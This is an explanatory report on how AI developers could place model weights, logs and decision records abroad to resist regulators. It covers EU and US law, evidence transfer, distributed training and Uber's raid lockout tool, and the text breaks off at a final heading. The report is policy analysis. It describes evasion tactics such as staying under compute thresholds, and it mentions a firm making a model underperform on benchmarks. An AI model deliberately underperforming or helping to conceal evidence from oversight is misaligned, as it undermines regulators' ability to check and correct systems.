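# Jurisdictional arbitrage of AI weights, logs and records to resist enforcement

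## What regulators ask AI developers to produce, and why borders matter

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of placing a company, its property or its data in a particular jurisdiction because the rules or enforcement there are weaker. Businesses have long done this with profits and tax residence. An AI developer could do it with evidence, by storing material that a regulator needs in a country whose law or government stops the regulator from getting it.

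The possibility of jurisdictional arbitrage matters because officials can learn only so much about an AI model from the outside. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, cannot judge whether developers meet their obligations without reliable information on what their models can do and how they were trained. That information comes mostly from the developers.

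### Weights, logs and decision records

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs are good enough, and anyone with the file of weights and enough chips can then run the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs.

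Enforcers can use a model's weights to test how it behaves. If the model scores job applications, for example, an investigator can submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests work well on systems like this because the model has one defined job, its inputs fall within known bounds, and a second examiner with the same data can reproduce the first one's result. Examiners typically use a holdout set, which is data that the developer kept out of training and for which the right answers are known. Such tests can also reveal disparate impact, where a system benefits or burdens one group more than another.

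General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are harder to evaluate. They have no single task to measure, so examiners test broad capabilities instead, and Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Under their distinction, a hiring tool built by fine-tuning a general-purpose model (training it further on narrower data) is one of the harder cases.

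Investigators don't always need the weights file. They can run the CV test through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. But a developer can swap the model behind an API without outsiders noticing, so having the weights gives investigators assurance that they are testing the model that scored the real applicants.

Logs are automatic records of what an AI system received, produced and did, which an enforcer can use to reconstruct events. Suppose the hiring model's logs show that it passed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women to the interview stage. The pass rates are 30% and 18%, so women passed at 0.6 times the rate of men. An investigator can calculate this without running the model, provided they know each applicant's sex, which the logs may not include. But logs rarely show why a model made a decision, so they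 usually cannot establish whether it penalized sex itself or something correlated with sex.

Decision records are the risk assessments, test results and internal messages that document why a developer trained, tested, released or withheld a model. They show what the company knew. If a test report from before the launch contains the 0.6 figure and a manager approved the release anyway, the regulator has a different case than if nobody had checked.

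### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed duties to keep and hand over this material. Most of them fall on providers, the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and for general-purpose models.

Providers of high-risk systems must keep their documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18) and their logs for at least six months (Article 19), according to a guide by the software vendor Flux Point Studios. A rejected applicant who complains after seven months may therefore find that the provider has lawfully deleted the relevant logs.

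Article 21 requires a provider, on a reasoned request, to give the authority the documentation necessary to demonstrate that the system conforms to the Act. The provider must also give access to the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 21*. Article 19, which covers keeping the logs, has the same qualifier. Both log duties depend on control, and neither article mentions where the logs are. A provider that runs its own servers abroad plainly controls the logs on them, but one that leaves storage to a separate foreign company can at least argue that it does not. The documentation duty in Article 21 is not limited to what the provider controls.

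That duty is weak in a different way, because it covers only what is necessary to *demonstrate conformity*. Technical documentation and test results clearly fall within the article. Much of what this report calls decision records probably does not, because records such as an email in which an engineer warns that the model marks women down are evidence of non-conformity. An authority would have to use its general powers of investigation to obtain them.

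Under Article 22 of the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorized representative in the Union before it makes a high-risk system available there (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 22*). The representative must keep the technical documentation at the authorities' disposal for ten years, according to the text that Blue Note Logic quotes. Article 54 creates a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Friedl (2025), a lawyer writing for the firm Taylor Wessing, notes that if a company appoints nobody, authorities can fine it and restrict or ban its product. The Act therefore puts a representative and the formal paperwork within regulators' reach, but not the weights or internal messages.

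Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale, full access to documentation and to the data sets that a provider used for training, validation and testing. The version that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces allows remote access through an API or similar tools, so the data need not leave the country where they are stored. Authorities can get source code only on a reasoned request and if two conditions are met, one of which is that they need it to assess conformity.

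Some of these requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the National Law Review lists employment among the uses that now have until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, which the Council of the European Union (2024) gave as twelve months after the AI Act entered into force, compared with twenty-four months for most other rules.

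| Article | Duty or power | Applies to a hiring system or its underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Provider keeps documentation for ten years | From 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider keeps logs under its control for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | Provider hands over documentation and logs on request | From 2 December 2027 |
| 22 | Non-EU provider of a high-risk system appoints a representative | From 2 December 2027 |
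| 54 | Non-EU provider of a general-purpose model appoints a representative | Since 2 August 2025 |
| 74 | Authorities get access to documentation, data sets and, on conditions, source code | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 91 | Commission requests documents and information on general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | Commission evaluates general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |

The authorities thus already have their Article 74 powers, but developers' duties to produce the files the authorities want to inspect are a year away. The Act also exempts any type of high-risk system on the market before those duties start until its developer significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A developer that rebuilds its model every few months may soon lose this exemption.

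For general-purpose models, the Commission's powers go further. Article 91 lets it request the documentation the Act requires providers to draw up, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

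Whether national authorities or the AI Office supervise a hiring tool depends on who built the model it runs on. Under the 2026 amendments, the Office alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. In those cases the Office can copy records, question staff, demand access to the system, and order the company to retain data and documents, which would prevent the company from deleting logs when the six-month retention period ends.

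### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies whose models take the most computation to train, and put heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, in effect every major developer in the world.

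California's SB 53, the model for the other two, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Employees who report risks can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This protection matters here because employees can tell regulators what they know even when the company's records are in a foreign data center.

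New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and incident reports. It has no whistleblower provisions and, like California's law, does not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit from 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such mandate in the United States. The bill as the Illinois General Assembly engrossed it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to explain how they review risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". They must keep unredacted versions of what they publish for five years, and the full audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, a period that Morrison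 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms for the law as signed. The bill also requires developers to describe how they guard unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer, but this does not cover a transfer abroad that the company's own management approves.

These laws require developers to publish and report information. They give state officials much less direct access to a developer's systems than the Commission has under Article 92. None of the three laws covers a company that makes only a hiring tool on a modest budget.

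### Why the power to make rules travels further than the power to enforce them

International lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. The power to prescribe lets a state make rules for people's conduct. The power to adjudicate lets its courts and agencies decide whether somebody broke those rules. The power to enforce, or enforcement jurisdiction, lets it carry out the law by searching, seizing or compelling.

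A state's power to make rules can extend well beyond its border, because writing a rule for a foreign company involves no action on foreign soil. Other states generally tolerate such rules where the company's conduct has a real link to the state making them, such as sales there. The AI Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market whether they are located in the Union or in a third country, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A further clause, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, extends the Act to foreign providers with no sales in the Union if people there use their systems' output.

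Adjudication falls in between, because a court can often hear and decide a case against an absent company. The winner then needs assets to collect from.

A state can normally enforce its laws only within its own territory. The classic statement of this rule comes from the 1927 *Lotus* case. France had objected when Turkey prosecuted an officer of a French steamer over a fatal collision on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, but said that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could apply its criminal law to the collision and try the officer because his ship had docked in Constantinople, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him. The European Union observes the same limit in the 2026 amendments. AI Office inspectors may enter business premises "located in the Union" and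 examine data there on any medium.

Under Article 92, by contrast, the Commission orders the provider or its representative to give it access to the model, so its officials do not enter a foreign data center. One of the main disputes in the law of cross-border evidence is whether such an order counts as domestic enforcement, because its recipient is in the regulator's territory, or foreign enforcement, because the evidence is abroad.

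### A test case

Suppose a developer registers as a company in country A and sells a hiring model to employers in country B. It keeps the weights, logs and decision records on servers in country C. Duties like those in the AI Act are already in force in B. Rejected applicants in B complain that the model penalizes women, and B's regulator opens an investigation. The example does not yet specify whether the developer has an office in B or why it chose C.

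B's power to apply its law to the developer is not in much doubt, since the developer sells there and employers there act on the scores. B can also decide, on whatever evidence it has, that the developer broke the law. Getting the evidence is harder, because B's inspectors cannot enter the data center in C, and a search warrant from a court in B has no force there.

The regulator can start with the employers, who are in B. Under the AI Act, companies that use a high-risk system must also keep its logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control, according to the website Agent Liability EU. If the hiring model runs entirely on the developer's servers, the employers may hold little more than the scores they received. Those scores could still be enough to calculate pass rates for men and women. But the regulator would need the material in C to rerun the model on altered CVs or find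 out whether the developer had seen the same figures before the launch.

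## What counts as deliberate jurisdictional arbitrage

The developer in the test case keeps its files in country C for reasons that are still unknown. Depending on those reasons, this could be arbitrage or an ordinary engineering decision.

A developer engages in deliberate jurisdictional arbitrage when it meets three conditions:

1. It chooses where to keep weights, logs or decision records, or which legal entity holds them.
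2. That choice makes the material harder for a regulator to obtain than it would be under a realistic alternative.
3. The developer chose as it did at least partly for that reason, and would probably have chosen differently otherwise.

The choice can be about which company holds the data instead of where the servers are. For example, a developer could set up a separate firm to hold its logs without moving any data. OpenAI also chose a legal structure, whatever its reasons, when it put an Irish subsidiary in charge of European users' data.

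The effect on the regulator can be a delay rather than a complete block. The comparison with a realistic alternative is needed because otherwise any foreign storage would count, including that of a company that simply keeps its files in its home country.

The choice of C counts as arbitrage only if the developer made it to resist enforcement. If the developer would have picked C anyway because servers there are fast, it hasn't engaged in arbitrage, even if it welcomed the legal advantage.

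This meaning is narrower than the one common in policy debates. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. A developer that moves its research to such a place wants lighter rules. The developer in the test case, by contrast, still sells in B and is subject to its rules, but B's regulator can't easily get the evidence.

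### Conduct that resembles arbitrage

Cloud companies copy files between data centers in many countries to keep services fast and to survive the failure of one site. This can inconvenience a regulator without anyone intending it. The motive can't be inferred from the technique alone, as the case of ExpressVPN (2022) shows. The company sells a virtual private network (VPN), which passes customers' internet traffic through its own servers. It can give a customer an Indian internet address from a server in another country, normally to make connections faster and more reliable, and it had run an "India (via UK)" location for several years. When India ordered VPN companies to store users' names, addresses and usage patterns for at least five years, ExpressVPN removed its servers from India and supplied Indian addresses from Singapore and the UK. It was using the same technique as before, but now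 to avoid a legal duty.

Companies also store material abroad for security. The messaging service Telegram encrypts its users' cloud chats and keeps the keys in data centers in other jurisdictions. Telegram says it does this to stop local engineers and physical intruders from reading user data, according to the text on ConductAtlas' *Telegram Privacy Policy* page. The separation also hinders the police, who would find only encrypted files in any one country, and Telegram has told users that authorities would need court orders from several jurisdictions. If Telegram would have built the system this way for security alone, it isn't arbitrage. But if a company advertises the effect on law enforcement, that effect was probably part of its reason for the design. An AI developer could make a similar security argument about its weights, which are valuable and easy to copy.

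Sometimes the law dictates where records are stored. Indian rules issued in 2022 require organizations to keep system logs within India for 180 days, according to the Internet Society (2022). A developer that stores logs in India to comply has not chosen the location. But if a localization law requires only that a copy stay in the country, keeping the sole copy there is the developer's decision and could be arbitrage.

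A developer that leaves a market gives up its revenue there and stops exposing people there to its model. ExpressVPN described its move as "ending operations in India" but kept serving customers there, so it did not leave the market in this sense. Leaving also doesn't resolve complaints about what a developer did before it left. If the developer in the test case withdrew from B and shipped its logs out while the rejected applicants' complaints were pending, the withdrawal could itself be a way to block the investigation.

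In arbitrage, the evidence survives and the developer can be open about where it is, because the law or government of C keeps the regulator out. Destroying or concealing evidence is different because shredding a test report, or denying that it exists, works just as well at home. So does locking the regulator out of records that have not been moved, as Uber did when it remotely locked office computers during raids.

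### Avoision

Much of the conduct that meets the three conditions is legal. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, discuss a wider class of such conduct, which they call "avoision". Putting savings in a tax-free account is tax avoidance, and hiding income is tax evasion. In avoision, which lies between the two, a firm keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

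The three researchers borrowed their method from computer security, where red teams attack a system to find its weak points, and applied it to the text of the EU AI Act. They included a tactic only if it complied with the letter of the Act, ran against its intent, and made economic sense for the firm. To show that a tactic was plausible, they pointed to current industry practice or episodes under other laws. For example, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

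They sorted the tactics into three tiers, according to how much of the Act would still apply to the firm:

- **Scope:** the firm tries to escape the Act altogether, for instance by adding a human who formally takes each decision and then arguing that the system has no autonomy.
- **Exemptions:** the firm claims a carve-out, such as the one for scientific research, and lets the results leak into its products.
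- **Categories:** the firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter class of duties. It might make a general-purpose model underperform on benchmarks to keep it out of the class that poses systemic risk.

Tactics that involve geography belong to the scope tier. Yew and colleagues observe that companies have long used server location to limit their liability. When Google faced claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the law did not apply because its conduct occurred in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, stressing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. Yew and colleagues also suggest that developers might train models outside the EU, because it is unsettled whether EU copyright law covers training there.

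Moving servers abroad looks like a poor way to escape the AI Act, since the Act also covers foreign providers. The provision that Yew and colleagues cite for deployers (organizations that use AI systems) depends on where the deployer is established, which moving a server doesn't change. A developer that moves its servers may therefore keep all its duties while making the evidence harder for regulators to reach. The paper doesn't explore this possibility because it is about which rules apply, while the test case is about whether a regulator can check compliance.

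Their passage on distancing systems from the EU market comes closer. A provider could run its models outside the EU and send the outputs to people there. Those people would make decisions that affect users in the EU, and the provider would argue that nobody uses the AI's output in the EU. Rule-based software could also make the decisions in place of people. In the test case, recruiters in C would read the model's scores and send employers in B a list of names.

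The Act's drafters anticipated something like this, and Recital 22, in its explanatory preamble, gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the clause on output used in the Union. But Yew and colleagues argue that a firm could still claim that a human, not an AI system, produced what reached the EU. Even if that claim failed, the arrangement would leave less evidence in B, because employers there would no longer hold any scores. They could still compare the men and women on the list with those who applied, but they'd have nothing to show how close the rejected applicants came to making it.

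No one knows how often any of this happens. Yew and colleagues report "(so far) little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, and no court had interpreted the Act when they wrote. Their taxonomy lists things firms could rationally do. Developers of hiring systems have also had little to avoid yet, because their main duties under the Act haven't started.

### Four versions of the test case

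| What the developer does | Lawful? | Arbitrage? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses C for speed, which also hinders B's regulator | Yes | No |
| Moves decision records to C before any investigation | Usually | Yes, if hindering the regulator was a reason |
| Makes the same move after a formal notice | Usually not | Yes, for the same reason, and possibly obstruction too |
| Never creates the records | Depends on whether a law requires them | No |

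Suppose a request from an employer in B takes 20 milliseconds to reach C and 120 to reach A. The shorter delay would explain why the weights are in C, and the logs too, since logs are written where the model runs. It wouldn't explain why the decision records are there, because a delay of a tenth of a second doesn't matter when someone opens a risk assessment. The developer might have another innocent reason for keeping those records in C, such as using one storage supplier for everything.

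An innocent choice can also become arbitrage later. If equally fast servers became available in B, and the legal department vetoed a move there because inspectors could enter the building, the developer would from then on be keeping its files in C to hinder the regulator.

Proton, a privacy company based in Geneva, moved an AI product before any investigation. It announced that it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of Switzerland because of "legal uncertainty" over proposed surveillance rules, and its chatbot, Lumo, was the first product to go. TechRadar's *Is Proton leaving Switzerland?* reports that the proposal would have required VPNs and messaging apps to identify users and retain their data. Proton chose a location and gave a legal reason for it. It is less clear whether the move hindered anyone, since Lumo keeps no chat logs on its servers for Swiss officials to request.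 Many people would sympathize with Proton, but avoiding a law can count as arbitrage even if the law is bad.

Moving records before an investigation begins can still be a crime. A US federal statute, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for knowingly concealing a record with intent to impede a federal investigation. It also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" an investigation, so none needs to be under way. Openly moving a test report to C and keeping it available isn't obviously concealment. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the developer moved only the report with the 0.6 figure and left it off the index that its lawyers search when a request arrives.

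A developer has far less freedom to move records after it receives a formal notice. Section 148 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence for a person who has received an information notice from the data protection regulator to destroy, conceal, block or falsify the material it covers. CVs contain personal data, so a notice could cover a hiring model's logs. Sending the only copy to a country whose law prevents its return could plausibly count as blocking it, but sending a duplicate and leaving the original in place would not.

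The best-known example of such a move involves the commodities trader Marc Rich. A US grand jury had demanded documents from his Swiss company, and in September 1982 a court began fining the company $50,000 a day for not producing them, as Circuit Judge Oakes recounted on appeal. Rich later promised to hand them over. Time reported that three days after this promise, customs officers stopped a Swissair jet about to leave New York for Zurich and found two steamer trunks of the documents on board.

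A developer that creates no records is not engaged in jurisdictional arbitrage, because it has none to keep in another country. ExpressVPN, for example, runs its servers in temporary memory and designed them to be unable to keep logs. This may be worse for the regulator than arbitrage, because no order or treaty request can recover a log that was never written. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider of a hiring system that keeps no logs would be in breach. But those duties don't require engineers to write emails about worrying results, and a company that tells its staff to raise them only by phone may break no rule.

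### Proving the reason

A regulator doesn't normally have to prove motive to order a company to produce its records. Motive matters when the regulator alleges obstruction, or asks a court to disregard an arrangement as a sham. EU courts have ruled on sham arrangements for decades, mostly in tax and company law, and their test for finding one is strict.

In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. Danish authorities had refused to register a branch of a company that did no business. The Court took the same view of tax in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-196/04* (2006), where Cadbury Schweppes had set up two subsidiaries in Dublin for the stated purpose of benefiting from the 10% tax rate there. The UK could tax the parent on the subsidiaries' profits only if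 the arrangement was "wholly artificial", which depended partly on whether the subsidiaries physically existed, with premises, staff and equipment. These rulings protect moves between member states, so they would be little help to a developer whose country C lies outside the Union.

Conduct can be evidence of purpose. *Emsland-Stärke* concerned an exporter whose goods left the Community and came straight back. According to the text on vLex, the Court required proof of intention and gave collusion between exporter and importer as an example of such proof. In *Halifax plc etc v Commissioners of Customs and Excise* (2006), it looked for objective factors showing that a tax advantage was the essential aim, and held that there is no abuse where the activity may have some other explanation.

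That last test would be hard to meet for data storage, because speed, cost or security is nearly always another plausible reason for the choice. It is also stricter than the definition above, which requires only that the aim of hindering the regulator changed the decision. So a developer could engage in arbitrage and still win under a test like the one in *Halifax*.

B's regulator would have to look for facts that the innocent explanations don't fit. Records that moved a week after the first complaint are more suspicious than records that moved during a migration planned two years earlier. A company that pays more for slower servers presumably gets something else in return. The security explanation becomes harder to believe if only the test reports moved, and staff in A open them every day while nobody works in C. The regulator can get some of this evidence from suppliers' invoices and network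 measurements without entering C.

The most direct evidence would be a message in which somebody proposes storing records in C because B's inspectors can't get in. That message is a decision record, so the developer probably keeps it in C with the others. Unless a copy remains elsewhere, the regulator may have to rely on an employee who read it.

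## How easily weights, logs and decision records can be moved

If the developer in the test case has a model with one trillion parameters and stores each as one byte, the weights take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Sending them to country C over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

The largest published models take only slightly longer to move. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights, and has 2.4 trillion parameters. vLLM's guide to running it, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, lists versions from 1.1 to 4.9 TB, depending mostly on how many bits store each parameter. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) called the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot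 stores most of the parameters in four bits each, according to its *Kimi K3*, and the released weights take up about 1.56 TB.

| Material | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the illustrative model | 1 TB | 13 minutes |
| Weights of Kimi K3 as released | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes |
| Weights of Qwen3.8, smallest to largest version | 1.1 to 4.9 TB | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Logs of a billion conversations a day, at 5 KB each, kept for 183 days | 915 TB | 8.5 days |
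| Logs on 2,000 job applicants, at 50 KB each | 100 MB | Under a tenth of a second |
| Mailboxes of 200 employees, at 1.5 GB each | 300 GB | 4 minutes |

The logs of a popular chatbot are the only item in the table that would take days to transfer. A regulator that acts quickly could order the developer to preserve them before the transfer finished. But this helps only if the developer waits to move the logs in bulk. A billion conversations a day produce 5 TB of logs, which the developer could send abroad as it creates them using less than half a gigabit per second. The hiring model's logs are so small that a regulator would have no time to intervene during the transfer.

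These times are only for making a copy. To keep material from a regulator, a developer also has to delete the original and every other copy, including backups, test versions and anything sent to suppliers. Deleting them all takes much longer, and the deletion commands may leave entries in the storage system's access records. Investigators who suspect a transfer can also ask the network provider for traffic volumes, since a terabyte leaving an office overnight is easy to notice on a bill.

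Once a developer has openly released a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and B's regulator can download them like anyone else. The developer therefore gains nothing by keeping its own copy in C. The regulator would still need the developer's logs to find out which version scored the applicants and whether the developer had altered it before use.

### Why moving the weights does not move the service

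A model can run only after its weights are loaded into chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). According to vLLM's guide, one copy of Qwen3.8 needs from 8 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs for a compressed version to 48 of the older H200s for the full one. Each group of chips that serves users holds a complete copy of the weights in memory. If the developer runs the model on servers in B to give employers there fast answers, it has weights in B, wherever it keeps the master file.

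Serving many users takes far more chips. The guide reports up to 4,300 tokens per second per GPU. A token is a fragment of a word, about four bytes of English text, so a billion conversations a day at 5 KB each are 1.25 trillion tokens, or 14.5 million per second. That would take about 3,400 GPUs at the guide's rate, or about 6,700 at the 2,170 tokens per second that vLLM measured with more ordinary settings. Both figures are probably too low, because demand has peaks and many models write hidden reasoning before they answer.

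That much hardware is hard to hide. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that an air-cooled server with eight GPUs of a similar generation draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, the service would use roughly 8 to 15 megawatts, and satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 megawatts. It would also need a power contract, fast network links and a building, all of which the host country's authorities can inspect, disconnect or seize.

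Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 shows that a company can release a model's weights separately from its own service. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it had run out of computing capacity. It still published the weights so that other organizations could run the model on their own chips.

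If the servers are in C, however, B's regulator may know where they are and still be unable to act against them. It has more influence over the connection, because customers in B have to reach the service at a network address and pay for it. B can block the address or forbid its employers to use the product. This stops the conduct but provides no evidence of what the model did before.

The argument from hardware is also much weaker for a hiring tool than for a chatbot with a billion conversations a day. In vLLM's test, eight GPUs processed about 17,000 tokens per second. If a CV and a job description total 3,000 tokens, those GPUs could score about half a million applications a day. They would fit in one or two cabinets in someone else's data center, and satellite images would not reveal them. B's regulator would do better to ask the employers which addresses their software contacts and whose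 name is on the invoices.

### Scattering the hardware

A larger developer could try to avoid notice by dividing its chips among many small sites. This would not hide much if the sites served customers, who need an address to connect to. Training a model needs no customers, so it does not reveal the sites in this way. Training matters to regulators because several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

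*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training spread across separate sites. Chips that train a model normally exchange updates constantly, so developers put them in one building. In a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before exchanging compressed updates with the others. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limited each site to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the strictest reporting threshold in any proposal. The sites had ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections and up to two years to finish.

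| Training run | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a limit in a proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| Training compute of Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

So a determined company could cross the EU threshold without owning a cluster that any proposal would require it to register, at about three times the cost of doing the same work in one place. The larger runs would produce weaker models than their compute totals suggest, because small sites have little memory and the developer would have to train a small model for far too long. By Rahman's adjustment for this, the 10<sup>26</sup> run would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The simulator also extrapolates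 far beyond published experiments. The largest published run of this kind used about a twentieth of the EU threshold, and the experiments behind the main efficiency estimates involved at most 16 copies of the model.

Rahman finds that monitoring internet traffic would do very little to detect the sites, which send less than 40 megabits per second and can encrypt their traffic and vary its pattern. Capping bandwidth would slow down ordinary households. Rahman recommends a registry that tracks chips, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and a reporting threshold based on a site's memory as well as its speed. The memory rule alone would make an evader run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Auditors could also follow the purchases, because a private company can't easily spend $441 million on chips and premises unnoticed. Rahman rates whistleblower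 programs as highly effective against private developers but not against states.

Rahman assumed that sites this small would escape electrical detection, but Parshall disputes this. A site with 16 H100 chips draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power when they close. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged 50 kilowatts or more, only 6 had comparably steady consumption. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity by comparing the power entering its local lines with the power recorded by customers' meters. It cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

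Parshall acknowledges that grid data won't reveal a site behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power, so inspectors would have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the 30,000 or so that the US workplace safety agency makes each year. That is feasible under a treaty that gives inspectors the right to enter, but B has no such right in C.

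Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) presents as the strongest sceptic, is more pessimistic. Mueller argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. This seems too strong for the runs that Rahman describes, which are spread over hundreds of sites. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the weights, and somebody has to buy, install and repair the chips at each one. Scattering the hardware makes it harder to see from above, but it also means that many more people have evidence of it.

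None of this would help the developer in the test case much. B's duties apply to the developer's model because employers use it for hiring, regardless of how much computation was used to train it.

### Why decision records are harder to relocate

The 200 mailboxes in the first table would take four minutes to send across a border, but they are the hardest of the three kinds of material to put beyond reach because people have to read them. Engineers write a test report, a manager comments on it, lawyers ask for changes and a contractor may have run some of the tests. Each of them may have a copy in an inbox, on a laptop or in a notebook, and they will still remember what was discussed if the developer deletes every file in A.

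A developer can use weights without any employee opening the file, because software loads them. Engineers use recent logs to fix faults and bill customers but rarely look at old ones, so moving an archive to C does little more than slow down searches. Decision records open quickly from another continent, but locking them away well enough to defeat a regulator also locks out the developer's own staff in A. If the developer gives staff access, their computers may keep temporary copies, and the login records in C show who opened what.

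Contractors make it particularly hard for a developer to maintain secrecy. An outside firm that tested the hiring model for bias has its own report, invoices and backups, possibly in B. The developer can ask the firm to return or delete everything, but the firm would then have a record of the request.

### Uber's remote lock

Companies have found ways to keep records from investigators while leaving them available to staff. In May 2015, about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered Uber's Montreal office with a warrant, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber's Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018). Managers paged a number that alerted a team at Uber's San Francisco headquarters, and the team remotely logged off every computer in the Montreal office. The investigators left without the documents, according to The Drive's *Uber reportedly had system to stymie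 police raids*.

Uber used the system, which employees called Ripley, from spring 2015 until late 2016, at least two dozen times according to a Bloomberg article reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list. Other companies have shut off computers during a raid and restored access once a lawyer had read the warrant, but Uber did it routinely. In January 2018 Uber confirmed that the tool had existed and could lock devices and change passwords from San Francisco. It told the Associated Press that it no longer used the tool (*Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US*, 2018).

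Uber's use of a "kill switch" to disconnect office computers from company servers was older and more widespread than Bloomberg knew. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, lists France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary among the places where Uber used it. The evidence came from 124,000 leaked documents, and VPNOverview identifies the leaker as Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe. One of the documents is a 2014 email in which Uber's European legal director told a technician to "kill access" during raids in France, with the chief executive copied in, according to Business Reporter's *Uber uses kill switch during raids to protect data*.

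The lock worked that day, and the investigators in Montreal left with nothing. But the practice did not stay secret, because it depended on managers whom Uber had trained in hundreds of offices and on messages that somebody kept. This is only partly encouraging for B's regulator, since the leak came years after the raids and a rejected applicant might not wait that long. The lockout itself gives investigators evidence sooner. If they see every screen go dark at once, they know that somebody abroad can restore access to the records, and they can ask a court to order it.

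Stanford CIS's *Uber's Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who saw "a general pattern of legal arbitrage" in Uber's conduct. Uber's lock did not involve choosing where to keep records, but an AI developer could combine the two. It could keep its decision records only on servers in C, give staff in B only a login, and cancel the login when inspectors arrive.

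### Telegram's split keys

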